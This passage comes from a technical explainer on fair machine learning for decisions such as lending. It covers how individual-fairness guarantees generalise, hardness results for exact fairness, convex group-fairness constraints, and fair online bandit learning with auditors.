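violations on the population with slack γ + g
≤ average ramp score on the population
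≈ average ramp score on the sample
≤ violations on the sample with slack γ.

A smaller g makes the ramp steeper and wastes less slack, but a steeper ramp behaves more like a jump and needs more data, so the required sample size depends on g.

The proof uses the similarity metric only to subtract a number for each pair of people, and that number is the same for every rule in the class. Even a very irregular metric therefore adds almost nothing to the complexity. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) points out that the guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about the metric.

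### Hidden counterparts

Exact fairness also causes a computational problem. Rothblum and Yona constructed a task in which a simple rule is perfectly accurate and exactly fair, yet no efficient algorithm required to produce an exactly fair rule can do much better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the problem's size.

In a simplified version, each person has 101 yes-or-no features. The first one determines whether the person will repay, and the other 100 are irrelevant. Without a fairness constraint there is nothing to learn, because the lender can approve everyone whose first feature is "yes". The difficulty comes from two possible metrics:

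- Under the open metric, any two people are at distance 1, so every rule is fair.
- Under the paired metric, each person has one hidden counterpart at distance 0, who has the opposite repayment outcome. Everyone else is at distance 1.

Under the paired metric, an exactly fair rule must approve both counterparts with the same probability p. Its error is 1 − p for the one who repays and p for the one who defaults, so its average error is ½ for any p. Even with unlimited computing power, no such rule can do better than guessing.

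The construction hides the counterparts with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. A secret string of 100 bits determines which irrelevant features differ between a person and their counterpart. The learner receives only the generator's output on this string. To find the distance between two people with opposite outcomes, the learner notes which of their irrelevant features differ, runs the generator on that pattern, and sets the distance to 0 if the result matches the output it received and to 1 otherwise.

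Anyone can therefore calculate any distance. But finding a person's counterpart requires recovering the secret, and trying every pattern could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. For the open metric, the published string is truly random, so it almost certainly matches no pattern and every distance is 1.

An efficient learner cannot tell the two metrics apart, so it must behave nearly the same way under both. If it finds accurate rules under the open metric, it also finds them under the paired one, where every accurate rule is unfair. A learner that is always exactly fair must therefore have an error close to ½ under the open metric too, even though the rule based on the first feature is perfect there. It could verify that this rule is accurate and fair on the sample, but not that it is fair to everyone.

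The failure appears in a method that is always exactly fair. The method starts with any rule h that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the sample and gives each newcomer x the smallest value of h(s) + d(s, x) over all sampled people s, capped at 1. By the triangle inequality, the extended rule satisfies the condition for the whole population. In this task, however, a newcomer is almost certainly at distance 1 from everyone in the sample. The method approves every newcomer, and half of them default.

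### What the hardness result leaves open

If one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient learner can be exactly fair under every possible metric and also match the best exactly fair rule, even if it can use rules from outside the original class. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A learner with unlimited time could succeed by checking every rule against every pair of people.

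Approximate metric-fairness avoids the problem, and Rothblum and Yona's efficient learner works on a version of this task. But it succeeds because the definition permits the violations. The accurate rule treats every person the opposite way from their counterpart, who is exactly equal to them under the paired metric. Two people drawn at random are counterparts with probability only 1 in 2¹⁰¹, so the rule satisfies the definition for any realistic α.

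The metrics in the proof are contrived, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge, and no regulator would choose a metric that contains a secret code. They left open whether exact fairness is feasible for natural families of metrics. In some cases it is. Under any one of their linear rules, two people's approval probabilities differ by at most half the straight-line distance between their features. If the metric is always at least half that distance, every rule in the class is exactly fair to everyone, and the lender does not need a sample to prove it.

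*The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (2026) considers a much richer class, with individual fairness as an example. The distance between two people is their largest difference on any one feature. The class contains all score functions that satisfy the Lipschitz condition exactly, so any rule from it is also fair to new people. However, Xue and colleagues proved that requiring exactness unavoidably slows learning when people have many features.

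### When the learner has only a sample of the metric

Rothblum and Yona's learner can look up the distance between any two people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) instead assumes that a panel has judged a small random sample of pairs, perhaps with some error. It also assumes that the metric may follow no pattern a learner could discover. Exact fairness is then impossible even with unlimited computing power, because the learner cannot infer anything certain about the other pairs from the sample.

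Metric multifairness applies to a chosen collection of comparisons, each a set of pairs of people. In every comparison, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance between the paired people by at most a small τ. If the pairs in a comparison are 0.02 apart on average and τ is 0.03, their chances differ by at most 0.05 on average, so at least half the pairs differ by no more than 0.1.

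Comparing only broad groups would give weak protection. Kim and colleagues describe two populations, one of which has better credit overall. The average distance between them is large, so a lender could satisfy the condition and still favour unqualified members of one population over qualified members of the other. They recommend a large collection of overlapping comparisons, such as all those that a few yes-or-no features can define. One of these may pick out the qualified members of both populations. If the collection also includes the comparison from the earlier example, between the protected group and its few identical outsiders, pairs at distance 1 no longer dilute the violations.

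The number of judged pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles it. It is also inversely proportional to the share of sampled pairs that fall in the rarest comparison. Protecting small groups therefore again takes more judged pairs, but here a regulator can compensate by deliberately asking the panel about more pairs from those groups.

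Jung and colleagues, who had students judge pairs of defendants, also proved a generalisation theorem that limits the average size of violations among random pairs. It allows judgements that no metric could produce. They describe it as slightly more general and somewhat tighter than Rothblum and Yona's theorem. The required number of people still grows roughly with the fourth power of the desired precision, as it does in the earlier theorem when a and g shrink together. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* gives a guarantee for new people using an auditor who only points out unfair pairs.

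### Overfitting on group fairness

Group measures can also fail to generalise. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on the COMPAS court data and measured the gap between men's and women's average predictions. They compared ordinary training with three techniques for reducing such gaps. All four produced a larger gap on new defendants than on the training set, especially when training data was scarce. Some of the fairness techniques made this overfitting worse, sometimes doubling it. A developer who reports only the training figures may therefore overstate how much a technique reduces the gap.

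*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives two conditions under which a small fairness gap in training carries over to the population. The model must not adapt too closely to its training data, and neither group's share of the population must shrink towards zero. Revealing little about who belongs to which group is not enough, because the model can still overfit to people's other features.

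Laakom and colleagues' theoretical limit on overfitting depends on the balance between groups through the factor 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each group. With 500 people from each, the factor is about 0.004. With 100 from one group and 900 from the other, it is about 0.011. In the second case, adding 400 people from the larger group would hardly change the factor, while adding 400 from the smaller group would reduce it to about 0.003.

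## How do convex constraints make fair learning computable?

If a rule is fair on a large enough sample, it will probably be nearly as fair to new applicants. But a lender still has to find the most accurate rule that is fair on the sample. Whether a computer can do this in a reasonable time depends largely on whether the fairness constraint is convex.

A constraint is convex if it permits every mixture of any two rules that it permits. A loss is convex if the loss of a mixture is never higher than the same mixture of the two losses. When both are convex, a rule that no small change can improve is the best rule overall, so an algorithm can search for it by starting anywhere and making small improvements. Otherwise, the algorithm can get stuck at a rule that is better than similar rules but far from the best.

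The fairness linear program is convex. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to choose between two rules that both satisfy the Lipschitz condition. For any two applicants, the difference in their overall chances of getting a loan is at most the average of the differences under the two rules. Neither of those differences exceeds the distance between the applicants, so the combined rule also satisfies the condition. Approximate metric-fairness, which tolerates a share α of unfair pairs and a slack γ, is not convex.

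### Why counting unfair pairs is a problem

Rothblum and Yona's linear rules multiply each feature by a weight and add the results to get a score z between −1 and 1. The approval probability is (1 + z)/2, so averaging the weights of two rules averages their probabilities.

Suppose a lender checks ten pairs of applicants, with α and γ both equal to 0.1, so that at most one pair may violate the fairness constraint. In the first pair, the applicants are at distance 0 but have incomes of 0.5 and −0.5 on some scale. The applicants in the second pair are also at distance 0 and differ in the same way in education. In each of the other eight pairs, the applicants have identical features.

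A rule based only on income gives the first pair approval chances of 75% and 25%, which violates the condition, and treats every other pair equally. A rule based only on education violates the condition only for the second pair. The lender may use either rule, since each violates the condition for only one pair in ten. Averaging the two rules gives each of these pairs chances of 62.5% and 37.5%. The difference of 0.25 is still more than the slack, so the averaged rule violates the condition for two pairs in ten, and the lender may not use it.

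The set of permitted rules therefore isn't convex, even for linear rules, because each violation counts as one, whatever its size. Averaging the two rules halved the size of each violation but doubled the number of violations.

### Limiting the average excess

Rothblum and Yona instead limit the total size of the violations. For each pair, they measure the excess,

max(0, |h(x) − h(x′)| − d(x, x′)),

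where h(x) is x's approval probability. The excess is 0 if the pair is within its limit, and otherwise it is the amount by which the pair exceeds the limit. The constraint is that the average excess over the sampled pairs be at most some number τ. In the example, the average excess is 0.05 under all three rules, so mixing the first two does not make it worse. In general, the excess of a mixture is never more than the mixture of the excesses, which makes the constraint convex.

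The learner then chooses the weights to minimise the average prediction error, subject to

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + ξ

for each pair, where ξ is a helper variable that is at least 0 and the average of all the ξ is at most τ. As in the proof that fairness generalises, the learner divides the sample into pairs that share no members. A sample of 1,000 people therefore needs only 500 of these constraints, while the exact program has to consider all 499,500 pairs.

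A limit τ on the average excess also limits the share of violations. If a share v of the pairs exceed their distance by more than γ, those pairs alone add at least vγ to the average, so v is at most τ/γ. This is Markov's inequality. Setting τ = αγ therefore guarantees that at most a share α of the pairs are violations.

Conversely, suppose a rule violates the condition with a slack of γ′ on a share α′ of pairs. The excess is at most 1 on those pairs and at most γ′ on the rest, so the average excess is at most α′ + γ′. Every rule for which this sum is at most τ satisfies the new constraint, so the learned rule does at least as well on the sample as the best of them.

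The gap between the two results is large, which is why the efficient learners achieve only the relaxed form of learning. With α = γ = 0.1, the limit τ is 0.01, so the learned rule is guaranteed to match only rules with α′ + γ′ ≤ 0.01. A rule that exceeds the distance by 0.05 for every pair has no violations under the original definition, but its average excess is five times τ.

Raising τ would remove the guarantee. With τ = 0.02, the constraint would permit a rule that exceeds the distance by 0.11 for 18% of pairs. But few rules are likely to reach this worst case, so a designer could try a looser limit and count the violations on fresh pairs.

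### Steeper rules and their cost

Linear rules change gradually. If two applicants score 0.1 and −0.1, their approval chances are 55% and 45%. An employer who wants to accept nearly everyone above a threshold and reject nearly everyone below it needs a steeper rule. Logistic rules convert the score z to a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−4ℓz)),

where ℓ is the slope at the midpoint. With ℓ = 10, the same two applicants have chances of 98% and 2%.

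Limiting the average excess is not enough to make the problem convex for logistic rules, because averaging their weights no longer averages their probabilities. Suppose ℓ = 10, and one set of weights gives two similar applicants scores of 0.3 and 0.1, so both are almost certain to be accepted. Another set gives them scores of −0.1 and −0.3, so both are almost certain to be rejected. Under each rule, their chances of acceptance differ by less than 0.02. Averaging the two sets of weights gives them scores of 0.1 and −0.1, and their chances then differ by 0.96.

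Rothblum and Yona avoid this by searching a larger class of rules in which the constraint is convex. A polynomial, such as a sum of multiples of z, z² and z³, can closely approximate a logistic curve. A polynomial in an applicant's features becomes a linear rule if all products of those features, such as income squared or income times education, are added as features. The constraint on the average excess is convex for linear rules, however many features they use.

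The list of products is infinite, but the learner never has to write it out. A function called a kernel, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had used for a similar purpose in 2011, gives the inner product of two people's infinite lists directly from their original features:

K(x, x′) = 1 / (1 − ½⟨x, x′⟩).

Here ⟨x, x′⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching features of x and x′. A standard theorem shows that the best rule needs only one coefficient for each person in the sample. With 1,000 people, the learner solves a convex program with about 1,000 coefficients.

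Steep curves need polynomials with very large weights, and rules with larger weights can overfit more easily. The required sample and running time grow exponentially with the maximum slope L. For L = 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula for the permitted size of the weights gives more than 10⁵⁸, and the required sample is larger still. A slope of 3 is moderate: it gives an applicant who scores 0.1 a 77% chance and one who scores −0.1 a 23% chance. The theorem counts as efficient because L is fixed while the other quantities vary, but its guarantee has no practical use at these sizes.

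### When the learner sees only some of the distances

Rothblum and Yona's program uses the exact distance for each pair in the sample. Metric multifairness, the condition that Kim and colleagues proposed, needs only a panel's judgements on random pairs. Written as a formula, it requires that, for every comparison S in the collection C,

average of |h(x) − h(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ.

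The average distance on the right side of each constraint does not depend on the rule, so the learner can estimate it from the panel's answers and treat it as a constant. For linear rules, the left side is convex in the weights. Minimising a convex loss subject to these constraints is therefore a convex program, even if the metric follows no pattern.

Averaging the distances also cancels out the panel's random errors. They would not cancel out in Rothblum and Yona's constraint, because it replaces negative excesses with 0, so errors in one direction would count more than errors in the other. But without that replacement, pairs within a comparison can offset each other. If one pair is at distance 0 and its chances differ by 0.4, while another is at distance 0.4 and has equal chances, both averages are 0.2 and the comparison passes.

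The definition still protects individuals when a comparison contains mostly similar people. If the average distance in a comparison is at most ε, the average difference in treatment is at most ε + τ. By Markov's inequality, the difference then exceeds (ε + τ)/p for at most a share p of the pairs. Here is what this guarantees when τ = 0.01:

| Average distance in the comparison | Half the pairs differ by at most | 90% of the pairs differ by at most |
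|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | no limit |

The last row shows why comparing only broad groups is not enough. The panel's answers show which comparisons contain similar people, so nobody has to know this in advance.

### Switching between fairness and accuracy

Kim and colleagues solve the program with switching subgradient descent. The algorithm changes the weights in small steps, each of which aims to reduce either unfairness or the loss:

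1. Start with any permitted weights, such as all zeros.
2. For every comparison, estimate the average difference in treatment under the current weights and subtract the panel's average distance.
3. If the result is more than 4τ/5 for some comparison, draw a random pair from it and adjust the weights to bring those two people's scores closer together.
4. If no comparison is over the limit, save the current weights. Then draw a random person whose outcome is known and adjust the weights to reduce the loss for that person.
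5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and output the average of all the saved weights.

The final average is fair because the constraints are convex. Every saved rule had an estimated result of at most 4τ/5, so if the estimates are accurate to within τ/5, its true result was at most τ for every comparison. An average of rules that satisfy a convex constraint also satisfies it. If the constraint instead limited the number of unfair pairs, the average could violate it even though every rule satisfied it, as happened with the rules based on income and education.

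The steps that reduce unfairness need no new judgements from the panel, since changing the weights does not change any distances. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of comparisons, but step 2 checks every comparison in every round, which is slow when there are a million of them.

The method can also repair an already trained model by adjusting its predictions for a fixed list of people, keeping them as close as possible to the originals. The guarantee covers only the people on that list. The repair requires the panel's judgements but not the model's training data. Kim and colleagues suggest it for an advertising platform whose advertisers cannot be trusted to treat people fairly, which resembles the original division between vendor and data owner.

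### How many judgements and how much computing

If each comparison contains at least a share q of the pairs sent to the panel, the number of judged pairs required is on the order of

ln(|C|/δ) / (q τ²),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Here |C| is the number of comparisons and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The errors in an average of k judgements shrink in proportion to 1/√k, which gives the factor 1/τ². The chance of a large error falls exponentially with k, so protecting many more comparisons takes only a few more judgements for each.

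High precision requires many judgements. Suppose there are a million comparisons, τ is 0.1, and the rarest comparison contains 1% of the judged pairs. By a standard bound on averages, estimating every average distance to within τ/5, with 95% confidence, takes about 22,000 judgements in each comparison. Because the rarest comparison contains only 1% of the pairs, the total is about 2.2 million. With only a thousand comparisons, it would still be about 1.3 million.

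Kim and colleagues proved that the logarithm is unavoidable. In their construction, each comparison is defined by a different list of yes-or-no features. It pairs people who have an odd number of "yes" answers on that list with people from a separate set. In one comparison, every pair is at distance 0. Until the panel has judged about as many pairs as there are features, several lists fit its answers. The learner must then treat the two people in each pair alike in every comparison that might be the one at distance 0, which makes its predictions almost useless.

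With 20 features, there are about a million such comparisons, so the proof requires only about 20 judgements. It shows how the number of judgements must grow with the size of the collection, but it does not show that millions are necessary. It also rules out protecting every large set of pairs with a small sample, because there are far too many such sets.

To avoid checking every comparison separately, they label each pair with its difference in treatment minus its distance, then use a learning algorithm to find a comparison whose pairs have high labels. If the collection is simple enough for such an algorithm to work efficiently, the search time depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their other negative result is that, if one-way functions exist, no method can be efficient for every collection and every metric while also producing nearly optimal predictions. The proof uses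 comparisons that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones, so finding the unfairly treated one is as hard as breaking a cipher.

### Constraints on groups

Another line of research applies constrained optimisation to group fairness and needs no similarity metric. Much of it uses equalised odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. In lending, equalised odds requires that people who would repay are approved at the same rate in every group, and that the same holds for people who would default. Unlike statistical parity, it allows a perfectly accurate rule even when the groups repay at different rates.

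One way to achieve this is to train a model without a fairness constraint and correct its decisions afterwards. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this fails badly. Suppose that half of all applicants repay, 95% of those who repay belong to group T, and 95% of those who default belong to group S. Suppose also that a credit record predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time in both groups.

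The most accurate unconstrained rule does not use the credit record and approves everyone in T and nobody in S. A correction that uses only that rule's decision and the applicant's group cannot tell good applicants from bad ones within either group. To satisfy equalised odds, it must give everyone the same chance of approval, so it is wrong half the time. A rule based on the credit record alone also satisfies equalised odds but is wrong only 10% of the time. The constraint therefore has to be part of the training.

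But training with the constraint can be intractable. Woodworth and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that finding a nearly optimal linear rule whose yes-or-no decisions satisfy equalised odds takes exponential time in the worst case. They therefore proposed a weaker condition, equalised correlations. It requires that the covariance between a person's score and their group be no more or less than the outcome accounts for:

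cov(score, group) × var(outcome) = cov(score, outcome) × cov(outcome, group).

For linear rules, the condition is one linear equation in the weights, so the learning problem is convex for any convex loss. When all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the condition is equivalent to equalised odds for linear rules. Otherwise, a rule can satisfy the condition and still have unequal error rates.

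*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar substitution for the "80% rule" in US employment guidelines, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The ratio of selection rates is not convex in the weights, because the decision about a person changes abruptly when their score crosses the threshold. The paper instead limits the covariance between group membership and the score. This covariance is linear in the weights, so the limit is a convex constraint.

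With two groups, zero covariance means the average scores are equal, but this does not ensure equal approval rates. Suppose nine people in S score 1 and one scores −9, while nine in T score −1 and one scores 9. Both averages are 0, yet a lender that approves positive scores accepts 90% of S and 10% of T. Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with more equal rates in datasets on income and bank marketing, but acknowledged that they had only observed this relationship, not derived it. They also claimed that equal approval rates make the covariance approximately zero, which is wrong because approval rates do not depend on how far scores are from the threshold.

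### Lotteries over ordinary classifiers

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) constrains approval rates directly. Its method chooses a lottery over many yes-or-no rules instead of a single set of weights. If a lender uses one rule 70% of the time and another 30%, each group's approval rate is 70% of its rate under the first rule plus 30% of its rate under the second. Statistical parity and equalised odds are therefore linear constraints on the lottery's probabilities, even when they aren't convex in the weights of any one rule. The fairness linear program is also linear because its variables are probabilities.

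There are far too many possible rules to list, so Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players. One player sets penalties for violating the fairness constraints, and the other picks the rule with the smallest sum of errors and penalties. After each round, the first player raises the penalty for any constraint that the chosen rule violated. The final lottery gives equal weight to the rule chosen in each round.

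Choosing the rule in each round is an ordinary classification problem in which some people have more weight than others. Suppose S makes up 10% of applicants and has too low an approval rate. The penalties might lower the training loss for approving someone in S by 0.18 and raise it by 0.02 for someone in T, so that the adjustments average to zero over the whole population. A member of S who repaid then has a weight of 1.18 in training, and one who defaulted has a weight of 0.82. A bank can use its existing training software if that software accepts weights.

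With enough data and rounds, the lottery's error approaches that of the best lottery satisfying the constraints. The gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people from that group in the training data. This guarantee is consistent with the hardness result of Woodworth and colleagues because it depends on the training software finding the best rule for any set of weights. Finding the best linear rule is intractable in the worst case, although standard software often does well. Kim and colleagues also rely on an ordinary learning algorithm to solve the hard part of their problem.

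These methods still minimise the decision-maker's loss subject to a hard constraint, as the 2011 program does, but they drop the metric and all comparisons between individuals. Statistical parity between two groups takes four inequalities, while the metric requires about a million constraints for a yes-or-no decision on 1,000 applicants. Without the metric, however, the decision-maker can still pick the wrong members of a group, and two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the threshold in every rule in the lottery. Equalised odds guards against some poor choices because it depends on who would repay, but it needs training data that record this correctly.

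The reductions method is now part of standard fairness software. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes a version in the open-source toolkit AIF360 that tries a grid of penalties. The sheet warns that the difference between two groups can be twice the user's chosen tolerance. The method compares each group with the overall rate, so with a tolerance of 0.05, one group can be 5 percentage points above that rate and another 5 points below.

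*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game between penalties and rules to decisions with more than two outcomes and to several fairness constraints at once. The 2011 program already allowed more than two outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues had noted that their framework could combine fairness definitions, but would guarantee nothing if the definitions contradicted each other.

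Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) build generalisation into training in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*. Earlier theorems of this kind, including those of Woodworth and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, bound unfairness only after the model has been trained. Bastian and colleagues use the training data to calculate upper and lower limits on each group's true rate. If these limits put one group's approval rate between 37% and 43% and another's between 30% and 40%, the gap is at most 13 points. Their algorithm directly minimises a combination of this limit on the gap and a similar limit on the error. It works for lotteries over rules and for a weighted majority vote of the rules, which gives the same applicant the same answer every time.

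## How are fair policies learned while decisions are being made?

The methods described so far train a rule on past records and then apply it to new people. But a lender's records show only whether the people it approved repaid. If it has rarely lent to some kind of applicant, it has little evidence of whether they would repay, and if it keeps refusing them it will never find out. The alternative is to keep learning while making decisions, which means some decisions are partly experiments on the applicants.

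Computer scientists model learning while making decisions as a contextual bandit problem. In each round, the learner sees the features of one or more people (the context), chooses an action, and sees the reward for that action only. A policy is a rule that maps a person's features to a probability for each action.

The learner has to balance using what it knows against exploring options it is unsure about. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena et al., 2022) describes a study of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. A contextual bandit algorithm raised the quality of the applicants selected for interview and more than doubled the share who were Black or Hispanic. Ordinary models trained on past data also improved quality but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The bandit algorithm achieved its results through exploration, and it did not guarantee that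 similar applicants had similar chances.

Regret is the total reward the best fair policy would have earned over T rounds minus the reward the learner earned while learning. If regret is 10√T, the learner's average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

### Never favouring the worse applicant

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness without a separate similarity metric. In each round, one applicant from each of k groups applies for a single loan. Each group has its own unknown formula linking features to expected reward, because a given test score may mean less in a wealthy group whose members hire tutors. Under the paper's definition, known as meritocratic fairness, the learner must never give one applicant a higher chance of the loan than another whose expected reward is higher.

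The most profitable policy already satisfies this requirement, because it always picks the best applicant. Joseph and colleagues showed that the requirement still slows learning. An ordinary bandit algorithm often favours an applicant about whom it has little data in order to collect more, even though that applicant may be worse. A fair algorithm can favour one applicant over another only when the data show with high confidence that the first is better.

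Suppose the learner is confident that group 1 repays between 70% and 80% of the time, group 2 between 60% and 75%, and group 3 between 50% and 65%. Group 1 is clearly better than group 3. But groups 1 and 2 could be equally good, so they must have equal chances of being chosen, and the same is true of groups 2 and 3. All three must therefore have equal chances until the learner has more data.

Without the fairness constraint, an algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to k, the number of groups, before it can guarantee better than trivial performance. The constraint makes that number proportional to k³, and Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can improve on this. For ten groups, that is about 100 times as many rounds, ignoring constant factors.

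When applicants also have features, the number of rounds needed to learn a fair policy depends on how those features determine the expected reward. The number is moderate if the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. It grows exponentially with the number of features if people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past defaults. The same problem is easy without the fairness constraint.

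Meritocratic fairness allows a learner to approve one applicant with certainty and refuse another once it is confident that the first has an 81% chance of repaying and the second 80%. The Lipschitz condition forbids this if the two applicants are close under the metric. Meritocratic fairness also assumes that the reward measures merit. A college that wants to admit disadvantaged students despite their lower predicted grades needs a measure of similarity separate from the reward.

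### An auditor who names unfair pairs

*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* separates fairness from reward. In each round, k people apply, and the learner sets each person's probability of selection before picking one at random. The expected reward from a person is a weighted sum of their features, with unknown weights. The probabilities for any two people in the round must differ by at most the distance between them, but the learner does not know the distances either. After each round, an auditor identifies every pair treated too differently, without saying by how much. The auditor represents a regulator who can recognise unfairness but cannot write down a metric.

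The fair benchmark is the policy of someone who knows all the rewards and distances and solves the fairness linear program in every round. The learner solves the same program with its own estimates. Take the three loan applicants from earlier, worth +3, −1 and −1 to the lender, who has money for one loan. The true distances are d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.2 and d(a, c) = 0.3. Here is what happens if the learner knows everything except d(a, b):

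| Learner's guess for d(a, b) | Chances of a, b and c | Expected reward | Auditor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53%, 23%, 23% | 1.13 | Names a and b |
| 0.1 (correct) | 47%, 37%, 17% | 0.87 | No complaint |
| 0 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.60 | No complaint |

The auditor objects only to the guess that is too high, but the learner can also learn when the auditor does not object. With a guess of 0, the program gave a and b equal chances, so the difference was exactly as large as the guess allowed. Since the auditor did not object, the guess was not too high. If a guess does not affect the program's solution, an error in it does no harm, and the learner ignores that pair for the round.

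If the same two people came back every round, the learner could find the distance between them by binary search, which narrows a range from 0 to 1 down to about 0.001 in ten steps. But different people apply each round, so the paper assumes a Mahalanobis distance. With d features (here d is a number, not a distance), the squared distance between two people is a weighted sum with d² unknown weights. The weights are the same for everyone, so an answer about one pair helps with later pairs. The learner estimates distances using a multidimensional form of binary search developed by Ilan Lobel, Renato Paes Leme and Adrian Vladu.

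Keeping regret low and avoiding fairness violations require different guesses about the distances. To keep regret low, bandit algorithms usually act on the most favourable estimate that the data allow, which here would mean the largest plausible distances. But these guesses are the most likely to be unfair, and each complaint may rule out only a few possibilities. Feedback on a guess in the middle of the plausible range rules out more, so the algorithm uses optimistic estimates for the rewards but not for the distances.

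Over any number of rounds, the number of pairs treated unfairly by more than ε is at most on the order of

k²d² log(d/ε).

With high probability, regret is at most on the order of k²d² log T + d√T, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. A learner without fairness constraints also has regret of order √T, so not knowing the metric adds only a term that grows with log T. Both guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses who applies. But the log T term can be large, because its factor k²d² is already 10,000 with ten applicants per round and ten features.

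The constraint applies only to people in the same round. An applicant on Monday can have a 90% chance of acceptance while an identical applicant on Tuesday has 10%. The paper gives two reasons for this. A learner should be able to improve without being bound by choices it made before it had learned anything about the metric. And if the constraint applied across rounds, in some cases no algorithm could keep both the average regret and the share of violations shrinking.

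### Learning without a formula for the metric

This method needs an auditor who checks every pair of applicants (45 pairs for ten people) and whose judgements fit a Mahalanobis distance exactly. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* removes both requirements. Its auditor names at most one unfair pair per round, and only if the difference in their chances of approval exceeds the distance between them by more than a set tolerance. The distances need not follow any formula and can change from round to round. However, this learner gets more information about outcomes. It gives each of the k people in a round their own chance of approval, then sees whether each was a good risk.

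The method turns each complaint into artificial training data. Suppose the auditor objects that applicant x has an 80% chance of getting a loan and a similar applicant y has a 40% chance. The method adds C copies of x, labelled as people who default, and C copies of y, labelled as people who repay. It then runs an ordinary online learning algorithm, with no fairness constraint, on all the data. The expected number of errors on the copies is 0.8C + 0.6C = 1.4C. Giving both applicants a 60% chance would reduce it to C, so the copies push the algorithm to bring the two chances closer together.

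C has to be large enough that the learner never gains from being unfair. In a round with k people, an unfair policy can make at most k fewer errors than a fair one. Suppose the fair benchmark has a tolerance stricter than the auditor's by ε. If C is at least (k + 1)/ε, any pair the auditor objects to adds at least k + 1 to the learner's loss compared with the benchmark. Fewer errors can offset at most k of that, so the learner's loss is at least 1 higher than the benchmark's in every round with a complaint. Limiting the ordinary algorithm's regret therefore also limits the number of complaints.

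Both the regret and the number of rounds with complaints grow in proportion to √T, while violations in the earlier method grow in proportion to log T. Suppose there are ten people per round, ε is 0.1 and the learner chooses among 1,000 rules. C is then 110, and one version of the guarantee allows complaints in about 315,000 of a million rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the limit is higher than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

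The limit on complaints also depends on an assumption that the 2022 version of the paper added after correcting an error in an earlier proof. The assumption is that, over the rounds without complaints, the learner makes at least as many errors in total as the best fair policy. This assumption could fail because the best fair policy has to be fair in every round, while the learner's current policy only has to avoid a complaint about the people in that round. The learner might therefore be more accurate in the rounds without complaints, and this advantage could offset many complaints in other rounds. The paper argues that this is unlikely when each round has a large group of people and the groups are similar in composition.

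If people arrive at random from a fixed population, the guarantee extends to people the learner has not seen. The final rule is the average of all the policies used, and it is approximately metric-fair even if different policies are unfair to different pairs. For example, if each of 1,000 policies is unfair to a different 0.1% of pairs, every pair is treated unfairly by one policy, but this raises the average difference in the pair's chances by at most 0.001. Over T rounds, both the extra slack and the share of violations shrink in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. Rothblum and Yona's theorem has a similar rate, but their learner can look up the distance between any two people.

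Yahav Bechavod and Aaron Roth later extended the auditor method to one-sided feedback, where the learner, like a lender, sees outcomes only for the people it approves. They also replaced the single auditor with a panel whose members can disagree.

### One policy for every possible applicant

Xue and colleagues apply the constraint to everyone who might apply, not just the people in one round. One person arrives at a time, and the learner chooses between two actions, such as approval and refusal. Each feature lies between 0 and 1. As before, two people's chances of approval may differ by at most L times the distance between them. Unlike in the auditor methods, the learner is given the metric, and in every round its policy must satisfy the condition exactly. But the policy changes as the learner gathers data, so two identical people can still have different chances of approval if they apply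 at different times. They leave fairness over time to future work.

The value lost to the constraint is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and approving someone with score x is worth x − ½ more than refusing them. The best unconstrained policy approves everyone above ½. It is worth ⅛ more per applicant, on average, than a policy that treats everyone the same.

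For L ≥ 1, the best fair policy approves people with probability ½ + L(x − ½), cut off at 0 and 1. Consider someone whose score is t above ½. Refusing them loses t, and the policy refuses them with probability ½ − Lt, as long as t is less than 1/(2L). People below ½ cause the same expected loss, so the total is

2 ∫ t(½ − Lt) dt = 1/(24L²),

with t running from 0 to 1/(2L). For L below 1, the policy cannot rise all the way from 0 to 1, and the loss is ⅛ − L/12.

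| L | Loss per applicant | Share of the attainable 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 67% |
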